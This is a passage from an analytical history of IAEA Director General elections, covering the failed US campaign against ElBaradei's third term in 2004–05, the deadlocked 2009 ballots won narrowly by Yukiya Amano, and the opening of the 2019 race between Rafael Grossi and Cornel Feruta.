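In public, the administration argued instead that nobody should head an international organisation for more than two terms. The ten largest contributors to such organisations had agreed on this limit in Geneva some years before, but only as a non-binding recommendation. In September 2004 Secretary of State Colin Powell invoked it and said ElBaradei should step aside. Powell admitted that governments had failed to follow the rule "more often than not" (Linzer, 2004, *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped*).

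Other officials made stronger claims. A White House spokeswoman said the United States had always supported the limit, according to a Reuters report in the New Zealand Herald. The Japan Times Weekly's *Minister turns down IAEA job offer* (2004) reported that Richard Boucher, the State Department's spokesman, said the limit was the only reason the United States wanted ElBaradei out.

The agency's history contradicts the word "always". ElBaradei's supporters pointed to Eklund, who had served for twenty years, and Blix, who had served for sixteen. The United States had sat on the Board that gave Blix his third and fourth terms by consensus. However, these precedents are weaker evidence than they seem. A government can adopt a principle late, and the Geneva agreement was only several years old in 2004, so it probably came after Blix's last reappointment in 1993. Long tenures are also a good argument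 for a limit, which the Philippines had proposed in 1991 and the United States requested again in March 2009, when ElBaradei was already leaving.

The administration's conduct in 2004 is better evidence against its stated motive of enforcing a term limit. A term limit applies regardless of an incumbent's conduct, so its advocates did not need to prove misconduct. Yet officials searched ElBaradei's telephone calls for signs of misconduct, and some told reporters anonymously that he was hiding damaging details about Iran from the Board. Linzer wrote that these anonymous officials offered no evidence of a cover-up.

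RFE/RL reported that many Board members accepted a two-term limit in theory but would not impose it on ElBaradei. Developing countries had a particular reason to object, because the limit would have removed the first Director General from a developing country after eight years, although his two Swedish predecessors had faced no such rule.

ElBaradei told Powell that he would stay if the Board wanted him. In his interview with Weymouth, he said that most other countries had asked him to continue, and that he wanted to settle the Iranian case and fully investigate the smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. He gives a more combative reason in his memoir, *The Age of Deception*, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Book review* (2011), saying that he sought the third term to stand up "against U.S. bullying". He was planning to run for president of Egypt when the book came out,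 and the Washington Post's *On the Future of Nuclear Diplomacy* (2011) warned that he presents himself in a flattering light. But if the memoir is right about this, American pressure helped persuade him to seek the third term.

### The search for a rival

The State Department's first choice to replace ElBaradei was Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister. Downer confirmed on 15 December that he had turned the Americans down, saying that he enjoyed his job. He would not say whether Australia would support ElBaradei. The department also considered Yukio Takasu, Japan's ambassador in Vienna, and Nobuyasu Abe, the Japanese diplomat serving as the UN's under-secretary-general for disarmament. Both appear to have declined, according to Pomper. Two South Korean officials and Sergio Duarte, a Brazilian disarmament expert, were also considered, but the IAEA was investigating suspect nuclear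 work in both countries, which hurt their chances.

Nominations closed on 31 December with ElBaradei as the only candidate. Rumours of a hidden challenger circulated before and after that date. The Wall Street Journal claimed that the United States had found a strong candidate who wanted the job. Arms Control Wonk's *ElBaradei to get Third Term* treated that claim with some scorn. In January, unnamed diplomats told the Associated Press that Washington would present a new candidate once it had enough votes for a motion of no confidence. No challenger came forward.

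The United States could block ElBaradei without a rival candidate, because the Board would open the race to others if he fell short of two-thirds of the vote. According to a Western diplomat quoted by Reuters, American officials expected his defeat to cause shock and indignation, after which several countries would quickly propose new candidates (Arms Control Wonk, *Moh-mentum*, 2005). But this plan required Governors to remove the man in charge of the Iranian investigation without knowing who would replace him.

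A challenger needed twice as many votes to win as the United States needed to block ElBaradei, and France, Germany and several developing countries had already made clear that they supported him. A Western diplomat told Pomper that possible challengers faced a "chicken or egg" problem, because nobody would declare without support or win support without declaring.

### The intercepted telephone calls

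On 12 December 2004, less than three weeks before the deadline, Linzer reported in the Washington Post that the United States had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching the transcripts for material that might help remove him. She cited three anonymous US officials. Those who had read the transcripts said they contained no evidence of wrongdoing. Some people in the administration thought the transcripts showed a lack of impartiality, because ElBaradei had tried to help Iran through a diplomatic crisis, while others saw only ordinary telephone diplomacy.

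Nobody in the administration confirmed the interception on the record. The White House and the CIA declined to comment, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had no information to provide. Mark Gwozdecky, the IAEA's spokesman, said the agency had always assumed this sort of thing happened. Iran's government accused the United States of breaking international law but said its talks with ElBaradei contained no secrets worth listening for.

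Diplomats thought the disclosure of the eavesdropping hurt the Americans. A European diplomat told Reuters that it only strengthened ElBaradei, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Gary Samore, who had advised President Clinton on proliferation, said he would have been shocked if there had been no eavesdropping. But he thought the news might make countries less willing to join an American challenge, and he doubted Washington had the 12 votes.

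The disclosure cannot have been the main cause of the failure, because the campaign was already in difficulty. Downer had refused to stand by then, and even Britain seemed reluctant. In Linzer's account, officials turned to the transcripts because they had no candidate and no clear support. The disclosure gave governments that already suspected a vendetta another reason to stay out of the campaign.

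### Bolton's lobbying and the allies' refusals

John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, led the campaign. One official told Linzer that Bolton and Powell disagreed about whether it was worth the diplomatic influence it would use up, when the United States could be lobbying the Board to get tougher with Iran instead.

By January 2005 American diplomats had approached 15 countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, and all had refused. "Everyone turned us down, even the Brits," a US policymaker told Linzer, whose article is quoted in The Washington Note's *Bolton's Wrath*. Her article added that most allies saw the campaign as retaliation against ElBaradei for questioning American intelligence on Iraq. Both the number of countries and the account of the allies' motives come from anonymous officials.

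Two former officials said much the same on the record. Robert Einhorn, assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation until 2001, told Linzer that other governments would assume the United States was blackballing ElBaradei over Iraq and Iran, however it justified the effort. John Wolf, who left the same post in June 2004, said that campaigns others saw as spiteful had made it harder to raise even legitimate American concerns.

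The fullest on-the-record account of Bolton's methods came from Lawrence Wilkerson, Powell's former chief of staff, who spoke to Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff in May 2005. Pomper's *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term* quotes his charge that Bolton "overstepped his bounds in his moves and gyrations" to prevent the reappointment. Wilkerson said Bolton went out of his way to speak badly of ElBaradei and made sure everybody knew that the United States would use its full power against them if ElBaradei came back.

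Wilkerson was not a neutral witness. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Democrats May Extend Inquiry on Bolton* reported that he had come to explain his objections to Bolton's nomination as ambassador to the UN, which the committee was considering, and he had worked for Powell, Bolton's chief opponent on this question. Published accounts of the interview do not identify any government that Bolton threatened. The United States paid about a quarter of the IAEA's budget, which Pomper counted as possible leverage, but nobody reported that it had threatened to withhold the money.

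Bolton gave the committee a different explanation. When Senator Chuck Hagel asked him about ElBaradei at his confirmation hearing in April, Bolton said he opposed ElBaradei because the administration believed UN officials should serve no more than two terms, according to The Washington Note. Steve Clemons, who wrote that blog and openly criticized Bolton, later called the answer a lie in *Lawrence Wilkerson Blows Bolton’s Reputation Apart*. But Wilkerson's statement does not prove that, because it concerns how Bolton worked against ElBaradei and offers little evidence of why.

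### The postponement of April 2005

The campaign weakened but continued after Bolton left the State Department, although an unnamed official had predicted in January that it might collapse. His designated successor, Robert Joseph, still needed Senate approval, and the United States had only a chargé d'affaires in Vienna. ElBaradei's supporters saw an opening, and the Group of 77 and China requested a special meeting of the Board for 27 April. According to Arms Control Wonk, Algeria sent a letter supporting him on behalf of the caucus, and Argentina and several other governments from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean sent their own.

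At the meeting, Russia called for ElBaradei's reappointment as soon as possible and China praised his objectivity. The European Union wanted more consultations to reach a consensus. The American delegation did not speak, according to VOA's *IAEA Postpones Decision on ElBaradei's Third Term*, but the Associated Press reported that the United States had opposed the reappointment that day. American diplomats may have made their position known outside the room. Ingrid Hall, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the Board, said that support for ElBaradei had grown and that members wanted a decision by consensus no later than June. An AFP report in Dawn said the delay was meant to give the United States time to change its mind.

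A Western diplomat who knew the Americans' position said they still hoped to win over traditional allies and reach 12 votes, Fox News' *IAEA Postpones Vote After U.S. Opposition* reported. They also thought a secret ballot might encourage defections.

### Why the United States could not find eleven votes

The United States had to win over 11 of the other 34 members. The Group of 77, China, Russia, France and Germany backed ElBaradei, so nearly all of those votes had to come from the remaining Western and allied governments. A European diplomat told Reuters that even Australia and Canada were urging Washington to support him. After the April meeting, another diplomat counted 34 of the 35 members as actively or tacitly in favour, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Postpones Decision on ElBaradei* (2005).

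Some of the tacit supporters might have abstained in a vote, but this would have helped the United States only a little. Even nine abstentions would have reduced the number of votes needed to block ElBaradei only from 12 to 9. The secret ballot offered more hope, because governments could have promised ElBaradei their support and then voted against him. But US allies could just as easily have promised Washington their votes and then supported him. The Board never held a ballot, so it is not known which effect would have been stronger.

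The lack of a rival candidate seriously handicapped the campaign, but it was probably not decisive. Samore thought the United States could not "fight something with nothing", and by April a European diplomat considered it too late to start looking. In 2002, however, the United States had forced out José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons organisation in The Hague, before anyone had chosen a successor. Samore explained the difference by saying that people regarded Bustani as a poor manager, whereas ElBaradei was doing a good job and "was right about Iraq".

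The campaign failed more because US allies saw it as retaliation than because ElBaradei had no rival. The allies could have voted against him without one, and some agreed with the two-term principle, but they did not want to help punish him. Britain, France and Germany also had a practical reason to keep him, since his inspectors were checking that Iran kept its enrichment programme frozen while the three countries negotiated with Tehran over it. A strong alternative candidate might have changed some minds, and the lack of one made it easier for the allies to refuse.

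By the spring of 2005 the United States was moving towards the European position on Iran. It had refused to offer Iran any incentives, arguing that they would reward bad behaviour, but that spring it began to support the European effort, according to NYU Law's *What Price, Peace?*. In early March the Washington Times (2005) reported that the United States might drop its objection to Iran's application to join the World Trade Organization.

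Bolton thought this change was a mistake. When he presented his memoir, *Surrender Is Not an Option*, to the editors of the Los Angeles Times, he said that he and others had stopped Powell from accommodating the Europeans in the autumn of 2004. Condoleezza Rice, who succeeded Powell, had agreed with him then but changed the policy anyway, he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Bombing North Korea in Syria?*. The memoir says she began to "wobble" over sanctions on Iran within months of taking office, according to Fox News' *Bolton Book*.

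This shift helps explain why the United States stopped when it did, since it now needed to work with the European governments that wanted ElBaradei to stay. The shift came too late to explain the allies' refusal in January.

### The meeting with Rice and the reappointment

In London in early June, European officials urged the Americans to settle the matter and back ElBaradei, arguing that the dispute was causing friction when both sides needed unity over Iran. *Washington Wavers on ElBaradei* (Lewis, 2005) takes this account from the Washington Post, whose sources were unnamed US officials and an unnamed senior European diplomat. Rice invited ElBaradei to Washington.

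They met on 9 June for about half an hour, half of it one-on-one. Afterwards her spokesman, Sean McCormack, announced that the United States would join the consensus, although it still believed in the two-term rule. An unnamed State Department official told AFP that ElBaradei had not been the American choice but was the only candidate, and that "you work with what you've got". AFP's *US Accepts New Term For UN Nuclear Chief* (2005) carried both statements.

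The Board reappointed ElBaradei on 13 June, by acclamation according to the IAEA (2005). Even then, the Board took a day to agree on the announcement. At a press conference, a Japanese reporter asked ElBaradei about the behaviour of Japan's ambassador in the meeting. ElBaradei referred the reporter to the ambassador and said members had disagreed only about when to declare their consensus (Iran Watch, *Press Conference with Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, 2005).

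### Did Washington obtain concessions?

Before the Washington meeting, a US official told the Post that the administration would lift its objections if ElBaradei would "get tougher on Iran". A European diplomat told Reuters that the Americans wanted some things in return for their support. JURIST's *US to end campaign to replace UN nuclear chief* drew on Reuters and presented this trade as fact, although Rice and ElBaradei had not yet met.

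Only anonymous sources described such a deal, while those who denied it gave their names. Melissa Fleming, the agency's spokeswoman, said the United States had set no conditions. Fox News' *ElBaradei Reappointed as IAEA Chief* reported that ElBaradei said he and Rice had not discussed his election and denied having agreed to be harder on Iran. Both sides had an interest in their version, since American officials wanted something to show for their retreat and ElBaradei needed to look independent. On the day of the appointment, a Western diplomat described a weaker bargain in Dawn's *ElBaradei reappointed head of IAEA*, saying the United States had backed ElBaradei in exchange for what it hoped would be a tougher stance.

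Lewis thought the conditions were spin. He argued that being "tough" was an attitude, not a policy, so nobody could say whether ElBaradei had complied. He also pointed out that the United States had no leverage, and one of its officials had admitted to the Post that ElBaradei would win either way. The strongest reason to doubt a deal is that ElBaradei did not need American support to keep his post, although it made the decision unanimous and spared both sides an ugly vote.

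ElBaradei's conduct that week does not suggest a bargain either. He told reporters that Iran had respected the freeze and given access to nuclear sites, but that the agency still needed more information about its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He said the ball was in Iran's court, as he had on 1 March, when the United States was still trying to remove him. Some diplomats who knew the agency's new report on Iran told the Associated Press that it was relatively mild, while another told Reuters that it was tough and had made the Iranians furious.

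According to RFE/RL, Rice and ElBaradei both wanted to make the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, the standard for all countries and to halt the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The second aim was not a concession by ElBaradei, who had already told Weymouth in January that it was wrong for every country to have its own fuel cycle and had called for a five-year moratorium on new enrichment and reprocessing plants.

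In September the Board adopted a resolution that declared Iran in non-compliance, the finding that some Western officials had wanted from ElBaradei. Governments made that decision, as ElBaradei had always insisted they should, though it might look like a delayed favour in return for American support. They made it only after the European negotiators dropped their demand to refer Iran to the Security Council, according to JURIST's *IAEA chief approved for third term* (2005). Days later, on 26 September, the General Conference approved ElBaradei's third term by acclamation.

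## Why did the 2009 election need two attempts?

In March 2009 the Board held six ballots to choose a successor to ElBaradei and failed to appoint anyone. Yukiya Amano of Japan led throughout, but 12 of the 35 Governors kept supporting Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa, just enough to block Amano. Three more candidates then entered, but none gained much support. On 2 July the Board divided 23 to 12, as it had on the second day in March. Amano won only when one of Minty's supporters abstained in the last ballot.

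### The two candidates

ElBaradei had announced that he would not seek a fourth term, so no incumbent was running. Japan and South Africa both nominated their representatives on the Board.

Amano, 61, had spent his career in Japan's foreign service, where he had headed the science and nuclear energy divisions and worked on arms control. AFP's *IAEA's Amano* (2009) reported that he had been on the Board since September 2005 and had chaired it in his first year. As chair, he accepted the 2005 Nobel Peace Prize for the agency alongside ElBaradei. Minty, 69, was a senior official in South Africa's Department of Foreign Affairs and had represented the country on the Board since 1995. He also chaired South Africa's council for the non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. Crail's *Five Candidates Vie for Top IAEA Post* set out both records.

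The Western governments' caucus interviewed Minty on 1 December 2008 and Amano on 8 January 2009. A leaked cable on the second meeting from the US Mission in Vienna, *IAEA/DG* (2009), called Amano's performance "proficient but uninspiring" and Minty's better. The Americans supported Amano, so they had no reason to exaggerate his weaknesses. They thought he was strongest on management and money, but money was also an awkward subject for him because Japan wanted to freeze the agency's budget in cash terms. The Belgian chairman joked that Amano would be the first Director General to support "zero growth". When Greece asked whether Japan's position would hurt his candidacy, Amano conceded that a freeze left the agency short. He preferred a budget that kept pace with inflation, though he doubted that even this would be enough.

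Both men addressed the full Board in early March. Amano presented himself as a manager who would visit nuclear plants, recruit more women and young people, and improve communication inside the agency. He ended by promising not to seek a third term, and some Governors chuckled because he seemed to assume he would get a second. Minty, the more polished speaker, began by praising ElBaradei's integrity and the standards he had set. He then referred to the UN Charter and President Eisenhower's "atoms for peace", the proposal that had led to the agency's creation, and called for more nuclear education in developing countries. The US Mission to the UN in Vienna doubted that either speech had changed any votes.

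Canada announced its support for Amano at that meeting, and the United States, Australia and France also worked for his election. An official in Washington told the Los Angeles Times that American support owed more to loyalty to Japan than to enthusiasm for Amano (*Nuclear watchdog agency fails to elect new chief*). Minty had the support of most developing countries. After the March vote he thanked the African Union but was disappointed that some of its members had not supported him. The Americans listed Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China as officially undecided, and had heard that Russia and China leaned towards Minty.

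### What the two sides said was at stake

Western governments wanted the agency to concentrate on safeguards, especially on whether Iran, Syria and North Korea were keeping their treaty obligations. Developing countries wanted it to help poorer members obtain nuclear technology and to press the nuclear powers to disarm. The Los Angeles Times described the election as a contest between these two approaches.

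The candidates' own views were closer than this suggests. Amano often spoke of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and said he had worked on disarmament for longer than on non-proliferation. But he thought the agency could contribute only in limited ways, such as carrying out inspections under a disarmament treaty, and could not replace the bodies that negotiate such treaties. Minty said that disarmament and non-proliferation reinforced each other, but he too told the Board that the agency was not a disarmament forum. He also called stronger safeguards indispensable.

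Amano and Minty differed little on technical assistance, known in Vienna as technical cooperation. Iran asked both men about paying for it from the regular budget, which developing countries had wanted since the 1970s. Amano said this would require amending the Statute, but he was open to it if the members agreed. Minty wanted funding to be "sufficient, assured, and predictable", but did not insist that it come from the regular budget. Amano had been more guarded with the Western caucus in January, when he said that "balance" between the agency's tasks did not mean matching every increase for another task with an equal increase for technical cooperation.

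Iran's nuclear programme divided the candidates' supporters more sharply. When Amano mentioned Iran and North Korea together in his speech to the Board, Iran's delegate pressed him to explain why, and he replied that he did not equate the two. Damianova reported in *Nuclear watchdog elects Japanese diplomat as its leader* that he was generally believed to be close to the American position on Iran. Former American and IAEA officials told Crail that the developing countries, China and Russia widely saw Amano as too close to the United States to be independent. The officials also said Western governments worried that Minty, who was outspoken, might politicise the agency.

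That worry came partly from their experience with ElBaradei. His critics accused him of politicising the agency when he spoke about Western double standards on nuclear weapons or about the Arab-Israeli conflict. But he had raised its profile, and many of its staff were devoted to him. According to analysts in DW's *Failed Vote* (2009), developing countries wanted another politically strong Director General, while the United States and many Europeans wanted a technocrat.

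The candidates differed modestly on the agency's political role. Minty pointed out that the agency, unlike other technical bodies, reports to the UN Security Council. He said the Director General should neither exaggerate this political role nor ignore it. Amano described the agency's work as technical but sometimes politically serious, and promised to act impartially under the Board's authority. Governments probably relied less on these answers than on the two men's reputations. The Los Angeles Times reported that many diplomats disliked both choices because they thought each man lacked the organisational skills, temperament or charisma for the post.

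### The ballots

Amano's supporters wanted to vote at the Board's regular meeting in early March. Cuba, Egypt and South Africa asked for a later date, and Minty's side preferred June. Taous Feroukhi, the Algerian ambassador who chaired the Board, settled on 26 and 27 March, which left time for new nominations if neither man could win.

| Date in 2009 | Ballot | Result | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
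| 26 March | First round | Amano 21, Minty 14 | 24 |
| 26 March | Second round | Amano 20, Minty 15 | 24 |
| 26 March | Third round | Amano 20, Minty 15 | 24 |
| 27 March | To name the leading candidate | Amano 23, Minty 12 | Simple majority |
| 27 March | Yes-or-no ballot on Amano | 22 yes, 12 no, 1 abstention | 23 |
| 27 March | Yes-or-no ballot on Minty | 15 yes, 19 no, 1 abstention | 23 |
| 9 June | Straw poll | Amano 20, Minty 11, Luis Echávarri 4, Ernest Petrič 0, Jean-Pol Poncelet 0 | None |
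| 2 July | First round, three candidates | Amano 20, Minty 10, Echávarri 5 | 24 |
| 2 July | First round between two | Amano 23, Minty 12 | 24 |
| 2 July | Second round between two | Amano 23, Minty 12 | 24 |
| 2 July | Third round between two | Amano 23, Minty 12 | 24 |
| 2 July | To name the leading candidate | Amano 23, Minty 12 | Simple majority |
| 2 July | Yes-or-no ballot on Amano | 23 yes, 11 no, 1 abstention | 23 |

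The UN Audiovisual Library's *IAEA / ELECTIONS* (2009) records Feroukhi announcing the 26 March results to reporters, and the IAEA (2009) published the straw poll results. The fullest list of the 2 July results is in *IAEA/DG RACE* (2009), a cable the US Mission in Vienna sent that afternoon. World Nuclear News' *Amano in the frame for IAEA leadership* (2009) also counted six votes that day and gave the same totals for all but the ballot that named the leading candidate, which it omitted.

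### The March deadlock

Nobody abstained on 26 March, according to World Nuclear News' *Voting begins for next IAEA chief* (2009), so Amano needed 24 votes. He fell three votes short in the first round and four short in each of the next two.

Japan lobbied 20 Board members that night and the next morning. Its prime minister, Taro Aso, telephoned President Lula of Brazil to ask that Brazil abstain, but Lula refused. French diplomats lobbied Argentina, but reported that it would vote against Amano out of solidarity with other developing countries. By morning Japan believed it had firm promises of support from about 24 governments. Amano was not optimistic, because Japan had received much the same promises before the first day's voting. He told the Americans that some governments must be lying. This account comes from *IAEA/DG* (2009), a cable sent by the US Mission in Vienna on 27 March.

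The lobbying had some effect. Amano rose from 20 votes to 23 in the first ballot on 27 March, and the Americans thought Ghana was among the governments that had changed sides. But Feroukhi had told the Governors that this ballot would only identify a leading candidate. In the yes-or-no ballot that followed, Amano received 22 votes for and 12 against, with one abstention.

With 34 votes counted, Amano needed 23. News reports said he had fallen one vote short, which is true only if the extra vote would have come from an opponent. If the Governor who abstained had voted yes, 35 votes would have counted, and 23 to 12 would still have been less than two-thirds. If one of the 12 opponents had voted yes, Amano would have won 23 to 11, and if one had abstained, he would have won 22 to 11, with exactly two-thirds. Minty had kept the 12 votes he needed to block Amano, so the American diplomats concluded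 that Amano's lost supporter had not affected the outcome.

Minty then lost his own yes-or-no ballot, with 15 votes for and 19 against. Only 12 Governors had voted against Amano and one had abstained, so at least two of Minty's 15 supporters must have voted for Amano as well, perhaps because they wanted the matter settled.

Reports differ on how many rounds the Board held in March. *IAEA Members Hit Stalemate on New Leadership* (PBS News Hour, 2009) counts six over the two days, which is correct if every ballot is included. *Vote deadlock throws open race to head IAEA* (2009), a Reuters report in the Mail & Guardian, counts five because it omits the ballot that named the leading candidate. DW listed the same five. *Start again in Vienna* (World Nuclear News, 2009) counts three votes on 27 March, which makes six with the three from the previous day. *IAEA Invites New Candidates For Post Of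 Director-General* (Dalton, 2009) starts its numbering on the second day, so the ballot for leading candidate appears as the first. Reuters had some reason to leave that ballot out, since it was not meant to appoint anyone, but it was the only ballot in March in which Amano reached 23 votes.

After the results, Minty asked for the floor and said he had hoped that those who "advocated change" in their relations with the developing world would act on their ideas by supporting him. "Change" had been Barack Obama's campaign slogan, but Minty later told the American ambassador that he had not meant the United States. South Africa's deputy head of mission was blunter in private and warned of "consequences" in other nuclear negotiations. Amano, visibly shaken, gave a short speech appealing for unity. Ghana's representative argued that 23 votes were close enough to a consensus and that the Board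 should not abandon that result. Under the agreed procedure, however, both nominations had lapsed.

### Why no new candidate broke the deadlock

Feroukhi invited new nominations on 30 March and allowed four weeks for them. She told reporters that the Board needed a consensus candidate, "someone who doesn't mark out clear differences like this" between developed and developing countries. Newspapers suggested compromise candidates from Argentina, Chile, Mexico, Norway, Hungary and Spain.

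A Latin American would have had a good claim to the post. No Director General had yet come from the region, and the American diplomats thought someone from a G77 country who could also win Western votes might ease the division on the Board. The best known of the three Latin Americans they had heard mentioned as possible candidates was Rogelio Pfirter, the Argentine head of the chemical weapons organisation in The Hague, but a Japanese diplomat told them in April that Argentina did not intend to nominate him.

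The Board could also have promoted someone from the agency's own staff. According to Crail, it had done this in 1997, when it settled on ElBaradei, then an assistant director general, as a compromise. In 2009 it had no obvious equivalent. Olli Heinonen, the Finn in charge of safeguards, had already said he would not run. Vilmos Cserveny, the Hungarian who directed external relations, would have struggled to win support because another Hungarian already headed the preparatory commission of the nuclear test ban organisation, also in Vienna.

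South Africa nominated Minty again on 21 April, although his remarks in March had suggested that he would withdraw. His return made it much harder for anyone else to unite the developing countries. The US Mission in Vienna's cable *IAEA/DG RACE* (2009) predicted that candidates from Chile or Malaysia would make little progress against him, and neither country nominated anyone. Takeshi Nakane, the deputy head of Japan's mission, thought South Africa wanted to keep a strong G77 candidate in the race because it expected Western governments to divide their votes.

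Japan renominated Amano, and the three new candidates all came from the European Union. Luis Echávarri of Spain had run the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency since 1997. Ernest Petrič, Slovenia's ambassador in Vienna, had chaired the Board in 2006 and 2007. Jean-Pol Poncelet, a former deputy prime minister of Belgium, was an executive at Areva, the French nuclear company. All three were likely to draw votes mainly from the governments that had supported Amano. The Americans thought Petrič had no natural supporters, because Western governments would choose between Amano and Echávarri and the G77 would vote for Minty.

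Echávarri had the best chance of the three, but it was hard for him to reach the final rounds, which were limited to two candidates. If Minty kept his 12 votes, Amano and Echávarri would have 23 to share, too few for both to have more than 12. To push Minty into third place, Echávarri had to take votes from him as well as from Amano. If he took only one from Minty, leaving him with 11, Echávarri and Amano would still have had to split the other 24 equally.

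The Americans wanted a final between Amano and Echávarri because they expected Governors to switch more readily between those two than between Amano and Minty. The ballots were secret, so the Americans had to estimate which 12 governments had blocked Amano in March. Six of the governments they listed seemed firmly committed to Minty: South Africa, Brazil, India, Cuba, Egypt and Algeria. Echávarri would have had to win over most of the others, which were Russia, China, Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico and the Philippines. The Americans considered Russia and Argentina the most likely to move.

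Echávarri could also have replaced Amano as Minty's opponent. But Japan had won votes from Afghanistan, Ghana, Iraq and other developing countries partly through its aid programme, and the Americans doubted that Spain could match it. If it couldn't, Echávarri would have faced the same group of 12 with fewer supporters from outside the West.

The straw poll of 9 June ended most of this speculation. Amano received 20 votes, as he had in the second and third rounds in March. Minty received 11 and Echávarri four, while Petrič and Poncelet received none. By the time the Board voted again on 2 July, only Amano, Minty and Echávarri were still candidates.

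### The decisive abstention

Echávarri received five votes in the first ballot on 2 July and was eliminated. The American diplomats believed these votes came from Spain, Russia, Germany, Romania and one other EU member. They thought that in the next ballot Russia and Spain voted for Minty to block Amano, while the other three moved to Amano. This would explain why Amano rose from 20 votes to 23 and Minty from 10 to 12. But it is still a guess, because the votes were secret and other combinations of governments could have produced the same figures.

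The Board then voted 23 to 12 for Amano four times in a row, in three rounds between the two men and once more to name the leading candidate. Each time, he was one vote short of two-thirds. He had also received 23 votes on 27 March, before the new nominations and three more months of lobbying.

In the yes-or-no ballot that followed, Amano again received 23 votes, but this time 11 Governors voted against him and one abstained. Because the abstention left only 34 votes to count, 23 were enough for him to win. If that Governor had voted no, the result would have been 23 to 12 for a fifth time that day. Amano would have needed 24 votes, and the Board would have gone on to a ballot on Minty.

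Amano also received one more vote in this ballot than the 22 he had received in the yes-or-no ballot in March, but he did not need it. Once the opposition fell from 12 to 11, 22 votes would have been enough to win.

The yes-or-no ballot made it easier for Minty's 12 supporters to concede by abstaining, but none did in March. By July the Board had been through the whole procedure once, and another failure would have left less than three months before the General Conference.

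It is uncertain which government abstained. On the day, the American diplomats suspected India because its ambassador had gone out of his way to congratulate Amano and its foreign minister was about to arrive in Tokyo. IDSA, an Indian research institute, confirms that India had at first supported Minty.

A week later, at a lunch with the Americans, Amano gave a different answer. He twice thanked them for persuading Argentina to abstain. Japan's foreign minister had also thanked the US secretary of state for this, according to the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG* (2009), a cable of 10 July. Amano had reason to flatter the Americans, whose aims for the agency were close to his own, but a foreign minister probably wouldn't thank another government for an intervention that Japan thought had failed. Argentina is therefore the more likely answer. However, Japan's information was incomplete. Amano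 admitted that Japan could confidently identify only 10 of the 12 governments that had voted for Minty in the first three rounds between the two men. The Americans gathered that Japan suspected Malaysia and Saudi Arabia of breaking their promises.

Reports also count the July ballots differently. Arab News reported that Amano won in the sixth round, which agrees with the American cable. An Associated Press report in China Daily, *IAEA chooses Japan's Amano as new chief* (2009), counted four, which fits the three rounds between the two men plus the final yes-or-no ballot. The 10 July cable places Argentina's abstention in the fifth round, apparently starting the count after Echávarri's elimination. Arms Control Today's *Amano Endorsed for Second IAEA Term* later reported that Amano had needed five rounds in 2009, too few to cover the ballots of both attempts by any of these counts.

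### How the Board closed ranks

A European diplomat told Arab News that "everyone looked a little glum when the result was announced" at the closed meeting, and another described total silence. The Board still had to formally appoint Amano the next day, and a senior UN official warned that some countries might object to choosing someone by so slim a margin. Arab News reported that a single objection would lead to another vote, in which Amano would again need two-thirds. His 23 supporters would not be enough if the Governor who had abstained went back to voting against him.

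There were rumours that Russia was unhappy and that a narrow win would deepen the division between rich and poor countries. After the vote Nakane, who was to succeed Amano as Japan's ambassador, met American, Canadian, Australian and French diplomats. He did not know whether the rumours were a bluff, and he asked the four governments to speak against any challenge. He also asked France to persuade Spain to accept a joint EU statement of congratulation. Nakane argued that the result was not divisive, because Amano could not have won without votes from developing countries. He also worried about September, when the General Conference would have to approve the appointment. A quarrel on the Board could have encouraged opponents to contest it there too.

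Amano later said that Japan had been fairly confident. The agency's secretariat had confirmed that the Board would first have to decide, by simple majority, whether to hold another vote, and Japan was sure of winning on that point. This would have made a challenge much harder than the press suggested. But Nakane's requests after the vote show that Japan still guarded against one.

Japan also asked the governments that had supported Minty to congratulate Amano at the next day's meeting. This gave them an easy way to accept the result, and by then they had little to gain from prolonging the dispute. Brazil's deputy head of mission, whose government had voted for Minty, told the Americans that everyone would want to treat the election as "water under the bridge".

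No one raised a challenge on 3 July. The meeting was open to all member states, and every Board member except Saudi Arabia congratulated Amano, though Albania did so only by joining the EU's statement. The IAEA (2009) reported that Amano promised the Board to strengthen technical cooperation as well as to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. He also asked Minty to stay involved with the agency, without saying in what role, and Minty agreed to cooperate.

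ElBaradei also helped. On 10 July he told his senior staff, some of whom had not wanted Amano to win, that whatever they had thought of Amano as a candidate, "this is now about the institution". In September the General Conference approved the appointment, and ElBaradei told the delegates that he trusted his successor to lead with "vision, impartiality and courage", according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA formally approves Japan's Amano as next chief*.

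## How did Grossi defeat Feruta in 2019?

Yukiya Amano died in office in July 2019, and four people ran to succeed him. For most of October, Rafael Grossi of Argentina and Cornel Feruta of Romania, the acting Director General, were one vote apart. Grossi then gained eight votes in eight days and won 24 to 10 on 29 October. According to diplomats, both the United States and Brazil supported him, although they had been on opposite sides in 2009.

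### An acting head who was also a candidate

Amano had missed several important meetings because of a long illness. Webb's *IAEA Leadership Opens After Amano Death* (2019) reported that news of his plan to retire in March 2020 broke on 17 July, the day before he died. According to *IAEA Contest Follows Amano's Sudden Passing* (2019), an article on the advocacy website Global Memo, the agency told its member states of his death only on 22 July, because his family had asked it to wait until the funeral.

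On 25 July the Board named Feruta acting Director General to ensure "the orderly and smooth functioning of the Agency", according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog names interim chief* (2019). He was the obvious person to keep the agency running. He had been Romania's ambassador in Vienna from 2007 to 2012 and had joined the staff in 2013 as assistant director general and chief coordinator, according to the IAEA's *Cornel Feruta*. In practice he was chief of staff to Amano, whose absences he had covered for many months.

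The press treated Feruta and Grossi as the front-runners from the start. Romania reportedly sent member states Feruta's formal nomination on 14 August. For the rest of the campaign, he ran the agency while seeking the permanent post from its Board.

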